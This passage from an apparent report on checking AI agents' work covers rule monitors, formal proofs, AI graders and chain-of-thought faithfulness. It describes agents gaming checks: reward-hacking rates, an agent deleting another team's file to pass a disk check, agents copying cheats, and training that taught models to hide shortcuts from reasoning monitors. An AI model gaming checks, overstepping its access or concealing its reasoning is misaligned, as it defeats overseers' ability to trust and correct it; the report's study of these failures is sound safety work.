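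Elkoussy and Perez tested how strict a monitor should be, using seven models on artificial procedures that required 2 to 50 tool calls. They scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied. One monitor blocked any call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but allowed the call if the agent repeated it exactly. This raised the average score of five models, in one case from 0.60 to 0.87, and slightly lowered the scores of the two that had done best without a monitor. A stricter monitor ended the run after three violations of the same rule, and four models got their lowest scores under it.

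Ending a run can also cause harm. If a monitor stops the payment agent after a transfer but before the ledger entry, the next run may treat the invoice as unpaid and pay it again.

Training can reduce the number of violations that a monitor has to block. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using their compliance score as half of the reward. The model's average score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, which is still low enough that it would need a monitor, and its correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. These gains can't be attributed to the rules alone, because the other half of the reward was for correct answers and for following the reference solution closely.

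### What the guarantee covers

Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies with the rules, it still complies after adding any call that Agent-C allows. Any run that ends normally has therefore obeyed every rule. The theorem holds whichever model proposes the calls, including one that an attacker has manipulated.

The theorem is about the record of tool calls, and it says something about real payments only under certain conditions:

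- Every action has to go through the monitor, and the monitor's own code has to be correct.
- The tools have to report the truth. If a fraudster has put a fake supplier on the approved list, the verification tool returns "approved" and the payment satisfies the rule.
- The facts that the monitor looks up must still be true when the call runs. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes them. Two copies of the payment agent could both find the same invoice unpaid and then both pay it.
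- The rules have to be the right ones. The example rule doesn't mention amounts, so it would let the agent pay a verified supplier ten times what the company owes.

Even when all these conditions hold, the check does not show whether the payment was wise or the invoice genuine unless a rule covers those questions and a tool can answer them accurately.

A model's compliance with the rules can also differ widely from its accuracy. In tests by Elkoussy and Perez, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a high compliance score of 0.87 but was right only 43% of the time.

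An agent can even satisfy a rule by doing nothing. For example, an agent that makes no payments complies with a rule against paying unverified suppliers. Another test required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in the results of the agent's tools. Stricter instructions made the larger models comply more often, mostly because they refused to answer, which left nothing to check.

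### Turning a policy into rules

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to translate them into formal rules. Dantas and colleagues consider this translation the bottleneck for the whole approach. Their main evidence is a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's translations followed the language's grammar in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%.

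These figures are a weak guide to how good an agent's rules would be today. They come from a single benchmark, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the review gives them its lowest rating for certainty. They also concern planning problems, which describe a whole starting situation and a goal, while a payment rule may be one sentence.

Other studies report better results, usually when the model doesn't have to translate in one step. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) had a model break software requirements into a tree of simpler parts before turning them into temporal logic. The translations had the right meaning 88.4% of the time. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) also suggests that prompting a model directly may not be enough. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy for Agent-C. The translation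 contained some unnecessary checks, but Qwen3-8B followed the policy and completed tasks at the same rates as with handwritten rules.

Wrong translations are hard to spot because they can still be well-formed formulas. A model might turn the supplier rule into "no payment unless some supplier passed verification earlier", or into "the agent eventually pays every supplier it verifies". Running a translated rule on short traces with known verdicts can expose such errors. The violating trace above exposes the first mistake, because the faulty rule allows that trace. Exposing the second requires a trace in which the agent verifies a supplier and pays nobody, which the original rule permits but the faulty one forbids.

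### Proving limits on an action's effects

Rules about tool calls can't guarantee that a payment will leave the company with enough money to pay its staff, because that depends on what happens after the call. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes proving limits on such effects. This requires a world model, which describes how the agent and its surroundings behave, and a safety specification, which states the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then proves that the agent meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, such as a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 that the agent will overdraw the company's account in a given month.

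Such a proof applies only to the model, and nobody can prove that a model matches the world. Suppose the verifier proves the limit of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The chance of harm could then be as high as about 1%, and a better proof would hardly reduce it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the agent's job require, and that where possible it should exaggerate what could go wrong. For example, to rule out an overdraft, a model could assume that no customer pays anything that month. The proof would then hold however late the customers paid. The proposal also allows several world models instead of one.

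Assuming the worst case works when that case is easy to describe and the company can still operate under it. It helps less against fraud, because a model in which any supplier might be fake would rule out every payment.

ProbGuard is a small example of the same approach. Its Markov chain is the world model, "never reach an unsafe state" is the specification, and a model-checking program is the verifier. The objection also applies to ProbGuard, because its mathematics can limit the error due to chance, given enough recorded runs, but not the error due to a poor choice of states.

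In 2026, formal safety guarantees for an agent's whole task are still far from usable in ordinary office work. Dantas and colleagues found no system that provides them, and the verified systems they reviewed handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions.

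## Checking the finished work: proofs, recomputation and AI graders

A finished program, theorem or set of accounts is easier to check than an agent's behaviour over a whole task, because it no longer changes and the checker can ignore how the agent produced it. How much assurance a passed check gives depends on what the user still has to trust. With a machine-checked proof, the user mainly has to trust the specification and the checking program. Tests and recomputation also require trust in the choice of cases and data, and an AI grader requires trust in another model's judgement.

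### Specification, proof and checker

A machine-checked proof shows, step by step, that the work meets a specification written in a formal language. A program called a checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid under the rules of logic, so it rejects a proof with a gap whether a person or a model wrote it.

Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a list of invoice amounts, and the specification requires each amount in the result to be at least as large as the one before it. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, this requirement is written as a postcondition. Dafny turns the code and the postcondition into logical formulas, and a solver looks for any input that would break the postcondition.

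If the function uses a loop, the author must also supply an invariant, such as "the amounts placed so far are in order". The solver confirms that the invariant holds before the first pass, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition at the end. This reasoning works for any number of passes, so the proof covers lists of every length, which no finite set of tests could do.

The specification is incomplete because it doesn't require the result to contain the original amounts. The table shows four possible results for the list 900, 250, 900.

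| Result | In ascending order | Same values, ignoring repeats | Same values, the same number of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250, 900, 900 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 250, 900 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0, 0, 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Empty list | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list or a list of zeros meets it, and the program verifier Dafny would be right to accept it. Also requiring the output to contain the same values as the input, ignoring repeats, would rule out both of these outputs but would still let the function drop one of two $900 invoices. The specification has to require both ascending order and the same values the same number of times.

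### How proved programs turn out wrong

When a model writes the whole program, it may omit the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published system that has a model write Dafny code and then translates the code into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and tested the system on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that they would finish and contained no illegal operations. Another 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. The remaining 3.4% had postconditions that did not, though some of these may have been good. The system's designers had not set out to prove correctness, so the 99.1% is misleading only if readers take "verified" to mean "correct".

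Vempaty and colleagues also built VCG, a system that rejects any program whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Of the programs that passed, 11.5% still failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, though faulty tests or translation errors could explain some failures. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any number that isn't negative, so a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

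Specifications of this kind also tend to leave out speed. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming-contest problems. After translation into Python, only six passed the contest's own tests. Another 44 ran out of time and two ran out of memory, but none failed because of a wrong answer. The translation may have slowed them down, but whatever the cause, a payment program is useless if it takes a week to match a day's invoices.

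One remedy is to test the specification. The VeriContest benchmark turns the postcondition into a small program and runs it on outputs already known to be right or wrong. For the sorting function, a tester would check an empty list as the output for 900, 250, 900. The specification would accept this wrong output, which reveals the gap before anyone relies on the proof.

### How often models can write verified code

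Success rates depend heavily on how much of the work the model has to do. On DafnyBench, the model receives a program and its specification and only has to restore missing hints for the verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best single model's score there has risen from about 68% to 89%. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave models only a formal specification and asked for the program and its proof. VeriContest starts from a description in words.

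| The model receives | The model must write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program and specification | Missing proof hints | About 89% in Dafny |
| Formal specification | Program and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean |
| Description in words | Specification, program and proof | 1.9% for Claude Opus 4.7, 5.5% for GPT-5.5, 7.8% for VCG |

The rows use different problems, and none of the tests used the newest models. VCG, which uses Opus 4.7, also had more attempts and more chances to repair its work than Opus 4.7 had alone.

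*AlgoVeri* (2026) suggests why the language matters. A model using Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, has to satisfy both Rust's strict grammar and the verifier's rules. In Lean, which mathematicians use to check proofs, models often cite lemmas that don't exist. Dafny automates more of the reasoning and leaves the model with errors that are easier to repair.

Most of the problems are also small. The benchmarks compared in *P³* (2026) consist largely of short functions and classical algorithms, so the paper adds a test drawn from real software libraries.

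### Proofs whose author doesn't matter

Mathematics suits machine checking because experts usually agree in advance on what the theorem says. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that the release included a version in Lean. Readers can run the check themselves. Lean's kernel, the small program that does the final check, applies the same rules to every proof, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's reputation or on how easy the argument is to follow.

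Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and that the proof doesn't rest on an extra assumption. Lean lets authors declare axioms, and an author who declared the conjecture itself as an axiom could "prove" it in one line. An earlier OpenAI release, in August 2026, contained ten mathematical results, and a mathematician must still check that each formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, OpenAI listed the twelve main statements with the axioms each relies on, so a reader has twelve statements to compare instead of 249 pages of argument.

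Little of an invoice agent's work can be formally proved correct. A company can prove that its matching program compares every line, but it can't prove that a price is fair or a report is useful, because neither has a formal definition. For those, it has to rely on checks that cover only part of the work.

### Tests and recomputation

A test runs the work on chosen inputs and compares the results with known answers. Ray and Thakkar distinguish two questions that testers often confuse: whether any input makes a program fail, which a proof settles, and how often real inputs do, which sampling estimates. A single failed test shows that a failing input exists but gives almost no information about how often the program fails in real use, because that input may occur every day or once in a century.

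Recomputation derives a result a second time by a different method. For the invoice agent, a separate program could take the opening bank balance, add the receipts, subtract the payments, and compare the result with the bank's closing balance. The check is most useful when the second method shares neither code nor data with the first. If both programs use amounts that the agent extracted from the invoices, both will repeat any amount it misread. Taking the figures from the bank avoids this, but a matching balance can't reveal a payment of the right amount to the wrong supplier.

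Some answers are much easier to check than to find. An agent might spend an hour searching 500 payments for the ones that explain a discrepancy of $1,240, but a clerk can check its answer in seconds by adding up the payments. This eliminates most wrong answers, though it doesn't prove that these are the right payments, since another combination might also come to $1,240.

### Tracing claims to their sources

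A reader can't recompute a court filing but can trace each claim in it to a source. Models invent court cases much as they invent lemmas, and no program automatically rejects them. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's database had recorded 2,334 cases of hallucination worldwide as of 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell during the year from 462 to 435 to 376, which Charlotin attributes mainly to better models and tools.

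The decline may be smaller than it looks, because earlier quarters may still be gaining cases. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, recorded 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, 150 more than about six weeks earlier. Only 117 cases were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters. The database also does not give an error rate. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that it covers, with a few exceptions, decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented material. It leaves out fake citations that no court addressed.

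Legal research products search a database of real documents and pass what they find to the model, which should prevent it from inventing cases. A 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that these products still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers. The study counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or if its source did not support it. The products tested were from 2024, so current rates may well be lower, but they are still not safe to use unchecked. In April 2026, in a case involving a lawyer who had used one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel, a US appeals court warned that the risk remains with tools from trusted suppliers.

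Each kind of legal error needs a different check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones and flags those it can't find. This confirms only that a case exists. A citator, a database of how later courts treated a decision, shows whether the case is still good law. Neither tool checks whether the case supports the point the brief cites it for. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a quick skim can miss this error, because the case often concerns a related area of law.

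Subtler errors may be replacing the invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court that in February described false quotations and misstatements of law as a common form of the problem. A program can catch a false quotation by searching for the words in the original, but someone has to read the case to catch a misstatement. Hicks also mentions tests in which the strongest models made concessions their client didn't need to make. Searching the sources wouldn't reveal that, because every sentence in the brief could be true.

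Removing a bad citation doesn't repair the argument that relied on it. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims that relied on them, which the court called a coverup. An agent that corrects its own brief after a failed citation check could easily do the same, so the check has to run again on every claim that lost its source.

### How AI graders work

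Checking whether a cited case supports a claim takes time, so a company may give that job to another model. The simplest AI grader is a general-purpose model that receives the task, the finished work and a rubric, and returns a score with reasons. Developers can also train a grader on work that people have scored.

An outcome verifier learns from one label per solution, such as whether the final answer is right. A step verifier, also called a process reward model, learns from a label for every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 step labels on model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Their verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. When choosing among 1,860 attempts at each problem, it picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared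 with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for taking the most common answer.

Multiplying the step probabilities penalises long solutions. If each step scores 99%, a twenty-step solution scores 82% and a five-step solution scores 95%.

Human labels are expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels solution steps without them. It has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often those attempts reach the known answer. A wrong step can get a good label if the model tends to correct it later. The method also requires a known answer, which may not exist for a disputed invoice until someone checks with the warehouse.

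### Agreement with experts, and known biases

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked GPT-4 and human experts which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. This result concerns preference, which is easier to match than correctness, though developers often cite it in support of AI graders. In 20 trials on mathematics and reasoning questions, GPT-4 failed as a grader 14 times, often because the wrong answer it was grading misled it. It failed three times when it first solved the problem itself and then used its solution as a reference for grading.

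The study also measured biases that have little to do with quality:

- Position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in only 65% of cases.
- Length. Padding an answer with a reworded copy of its own list fooled two other models 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time.
- Its own style. GPT-4 seemed to favour its own answers, though the data were too limited to settle the point.

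These models are old, and newer graders are probably harder to fool. The tests are still easy to repeat, and a company can swap, pad and reword work it has already marked to see whether its grader's marks change. A grader can agree with people on most work and still miss many of the failures, as the one that Broadwater and Broadwater tested did, so a high agreement rate isn't enough by itself. The grader also needs access to the ledger, since a failed run can end with an ordinary closing message.

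### What an imperfect checker achieves

Suppose the invoice agent gets 95% of its tasks right, and a checker catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 5% of the correct work. Out of 10,000 tasks, the agent gets 9,500 right and 500 wrong. The checker rejects 450 of the wrong results and 475 of the correct ones. It accepts the other 9,075, of which 50 are wrong. Checking therefore reduces the error rate from 5% to 0.55% in the accepted work, but 51% of the 925 rejected results are correct.

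In general, if an agent has error rate e and the checker catches a share d of errors and rejects a share f of correct work, the error rate among accepted results is e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]. The table compares different agents with the checker held fixed.

| Agent's error rate | Error rate among accepted work | Share of rejections that are of correct work |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 18% |
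| 5% | 0.55% | 51% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 98% |

As the agent improves, nearly every rejection becomes a false alarm, even though the checker is as good as before. Whoever reviews the rejections will learn to expect that the agent was right, and may start approving the few outputs that are actually wrong.

### Why the real result is worse

The calculation assumes that the checker catches 90% of this agent's errors. That figure may not apply if the company measured it on planted errors or on another model's mistakes. Models tend to make errors on the same inputs, so a checker similar to the agent is more likely to miss the agent's errors than other errors. Suppose the checker shares the agent's mistake in 100 of the 500 errors and accepts them all, but catches 90% of the other 400. It now accepts 140 errors, and the error rate among accepted work rises to 1.5%.

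A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one missed. A fully independent checker with the same catch and false-alarm rates would reduce the 50 missed errors to five, for an error rate of 0.06%. A checker that missed the same 50 errors would still reject another 451 correct results, raising the error rate slightly to 0.58%.

Sending rejected work back to the agent can undo most of the benefit of checking. Suppose the agent always fails on the same 5% of tasks, and the checker has an independent 10% chance of missing the error on each attempt. After five attempts, the checker will have accepted a wrong answer on 41% of those tasks, and 2.1% of all accepted work will be wrong. With unlimited attempts, the checker eventually accepts an answer for every task and the error rate returns to 5%, so retries must be limited for the check to reduce errors.

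### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can find a checker's weak spot by accident over repeated attempts, but some agents search for one deliberately. Reward hacking means satisfying a check while defeating its purpose. The tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) offer several such shortcuts, including skipping a required verification step, working out the answer from stray metadata, and tampering with the grading functions.

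The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the ranking.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
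| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent that had to free space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The deletion freed the space, so a check on disk space would have passed. With only 25 scenarios, small differences in the ranking mean little. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the ranking is far too large to be due to chance.

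Even a low rate of cheating matters when the checker misses every case. If the invoice agent cheated on 0.8% of its tasks and the checker caught none of it, 80 bad results per 10,000 tasks would be accepted, more than the 50 honest errors the checker missed. A real accounts department may offer more or fewer temptations to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, and rates vary widely with the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks.

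Published rates of cheating probably understate the problem, because evaluators can count only the cases they notice. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a model to search agents' records for cheating and treats its results as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case its search tool flagged, which removes false alarms but can't recover the cases the tool missed. Obvious cheating is easier to find. In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), coding agents could edit the test files or write the expected answers straight into their programs. An AI grader detected the unambiguous cases very well, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

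*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts and uses a program to detect when an agent takes one, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. A company could test its invoice agent the same way, for instance by leaving a file of "approved totals" that the agent could open but wouldn't need if it did the work properly. This detects only cheating that uses the shortcuts someone thought to plant. To prevent cheating, the company also has to keep the checker, its data and its expected answers where the agent can't change them.

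Rejecting a cheat doesn't always stop other agents from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When told that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. A company that runs several invoice agents should therefore remove rejected work from their shared record rather than just label it as rejected.

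## What written reasoning and action logs reveal

A check on finished work can miss cheating and rarely shows why an agent made an honest mistake. To investigate either, an auditor has to look at the trajectory, which contains the model's written reasoning and a log of its tool calls. As long as every action goes through the scaffold, the log is accurate whatever the model writes. But it doesn't show why the agent acted, and the reasons the model writes down may not be the real ones.

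### Readable, sound and faithful

Suppose the invoice agent writes that the invoice, order and receipt all show 40 units at $22, and then pays $880. A clerk can follow this reasoning, and it is sound if the documents do show those figures. Even then, the comparison may not be why the agent paid. The agent might pay any invoice from a familiar supplier, and write out a comparison because clerks usually justify payments that way.

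Written reasoning is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for faithfulness. Under these requirements, the text must include the causes that mattered and how they fit together, but it doesn't have to cover every internal calculation.

| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a failure |
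|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each written step affects the conclusion | A tester changes "the quantities match" to "the quantities differ", and the agent still pays |
| Causal dependence | The conclusion comes from the written steps | The agent compares the documents correctly in writing, but pays because a note on the invoice claims a manager approved it |
| Completeness | The text includes every important cause | The match influenced the payment, but so did the supplier's familiar name, which the text leaves out |
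| Soundness | The steps follow correct logic and the rules of the field | The agent writes that 40 units at $22 cost $900, then pays the correct $880 |

Soundness fits awkwardly with the other three requirements and is better judged separately from whether the reasoning caused the action. Barez and colleagues call all four jointly necessary, but they also acknowledge that a model can reason badly, and an accurate account of bad reasoning would be unsound. If the agent mistakenly writes $900 and then pays $900, the text still shows an auditor exactly where the error arose.

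### Testing with planted hints

In the usual test of faithfulness, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to one of the answers, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and complete reasoning would mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

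Other models vary widely in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how acknowledgment is judged. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

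Many models write their reasoning first and then a separate answer for the user, and the two can differ. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases where a model had chosen a wrong answer suggested by a hint, and searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
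| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 92.5% of cases. Someone who read only that model's final explanation would almost never learn what had influenced it.

The word search is crude because it misses paraphrases and counts words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in long reasoning for unrelated reasons. Some of the models would also have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint, and so had nothing to acknowledge. The large gap between reasoning and answer is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

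### Which steps change the answer

A hint test gives one result for a whole response, but Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step. They cut off a model's solution after every step and had the model finish it 50 times from each point. A step's importance is how much it changes the share of continuations that reach the original final answer.

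Two reasoning steps that read alike can differ greatly in how much they change the chance of reaching the final answer. In one geometry solution, the model checked whether it had misread the problem, which changed nothing. Later it checked whether it had placed point A wrongly, which uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

In a small model's solutions to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of steps were important, meaning that they shifted the chance of a correct final answer by more than ten percentage points. Language models that read the solutions were bad at identifying these steps, and the best scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Du and colleagues then trained models specifically to find them. Among the 0.5% of steps each model ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important when the final answer was wrong,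 but only 8% to 16% were when it was right.

Reading an agent's reasoning may therefore help more after a failure than when deciding whether to trust a success. The result for failures was better partly because wrong solutions often went wrong at the step that stated the final answer, which is easy to spot. A score of zero on this measure also doesn't prove that a step was unnecessary, because writing down a necessary calculation doesn't change the chance of success if the model was already certain to carry it out.

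Measuring importance this way takes a lot of compute, since a solution with 300 steps needs 15,000 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, describes a method that needs less. It estimates the influence of each part of the reasoning from the probabilities the model assigns to later text, and the compute required grows only in proportion to the number of parts. On five datasets and four models, its estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of alternative methods.

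### How often researchers rely on written reasoning

Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, the most recent from June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify what each one claimed. In 21.7% of the papers, a central method or safety argument would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. The share was 40% for medical papers (14 of 35) and 23% for law and finance together (3 of 13). With only 13 papers, the true share for law and finance could be anywhere from 8% to 50%.

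Some of the medical papers describe systems that read a scan and justify a diagnosis step by step, and in some of the legal papers, models reason in syllogisms before they predict a judgment. Such text can look like professional reasoning even when the model reached its conclusion in another way. A doctor can still use the text to check a diagnosis against textbook knowledge. This tests whether the argument is sound, but it will not reveal whether the model relied on an accidental feature of the scan.

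### The case for written reasoning

Hint tests can overstate how unfaithful a model's written reasoning is, a caution that Barez and colleagues attribute to Zaman and Srivastava. One reason is that written reasoning can omit an influence without stating anything false. A model might weigh a professor's opinion along with the arguments for each answer, then write down only the arguments. Its written reasoning would be incomplete, but those arguments could still have influenced its choice.

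Incomplete reasoning can also be enough for monitoring, because someone watching for misconduct needs only a sign that something is wrong. In Rupawalla's bank test, a single line about an imagined evaluator explained why Gemini had split a credit in two. Barez and colleagues cite research at OpenAI in which written reasoning exposed reward hacking by agents in training. They recommend keeping written reasoning for monitoring, but object to treating it as an explanation without further tests.

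Barez and colleagues argue that a model's stated reasoning should meet a higher standard than a person's, although people rationalise their decisions too. In critical fields, investigators can test a person's account against documents and other direct evidence, while users often accept a model's reasoning without testing it. Researchers also have more freedom to inspect a model's internal computation than a person's thoughts, and they have examined that computation in a few cases of false reasoning.

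The best argument for written reasoning concerns tasks that a model can't do without it. If an agent has to add up 60 payments and can't do so in one pass, the running totals it writes are part of the calculation, so an error in one of them should change the result.

Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by planting errors in a model's correct multi-step answers. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model sometimes ignored the altered step, sometimes pointed out the mistake and sometimes followed the error to a wrong answer. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B.

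| Questions | Usual accuracy | Continuations that followed the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and professional knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the mathematics problems had altered numbers and the others had altered statements. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the two kinds of error. Altered statements misled the model in 6.5% of continuations on school mathematics, while altered numbers misled it in 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. Du and colleagues did not plant errors, but they found a similar pattern: solutions to easier problems were less likely to contain even one important step.

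These results may not fully apply to current agents. The models in both studies are small. A model that follows a planted error on a hard problem may have failed to detect it, so following the error doesn't show how much the model depends on steps it writes itself. In a model trained specifically to reason, as the models behind most current agents are, errors spread less often and difficulty made less difference.

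### Hard tasks and routine ones

Matching three documents that agree is easy for the invoice agent, so the model can probably decide to pay without relying on the reasoning it writes. A tidy explanation is therefore weak evidence about why it paid. The company learns more by comparing the documents and the ledger directly, which a program can do for every payment.

Finding out why a year's accounts don't balance is harder, so the agent's written steps are more likely to shape its result. An accountant who reads them therefore has a better chance of finding the real error. But when the result depends on the written steps, a wrong figure from a tool or a false statement in a supplier's email can enter the reasoning and affect the conclusion.

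According to Jia and Mu, an agent's written reasoning gives a monitor no useful information on easy tasks, and on hard tasks errors spread before any monitor can intervene. The second problem is less serious for an agent that acts through tools, because the scaffold can hold an action such as a payment while a monitor reads the reasoning behind it. The first problem may get worse as models improve, because a task that was hard for one model may be easy for its successor, which may no longer need to write out the steps. A company that found its agent's reasoning informative would therefore have to check whether it still is after an upgrade.

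The company can run a simple test by changing the quantity on a goods receipt and checking whether the payment and the stated reason change together. If only the payment changes, the stated reason was incomplete or false.

### How training on the reasoning can spoil it

Developers train models by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. Suppose a developer notices that a model's reasoning discusses shortcuts, and penalises reasoning that mentions them. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If the shortcuts still earn a reward, training favours taking them without mentioning them.

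Google found this effect in one of its own training runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.

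If those signs track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. Someone who only counted mentions would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The run was small and not part of any production model. But mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable Google run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, so the penalty likely caused the drop. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

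OpenAI's researchers had seen the same thing when they made a monitor of the models' reasoning part of the training reward. According to Barez and colleagues, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still using the forbidden strategy.

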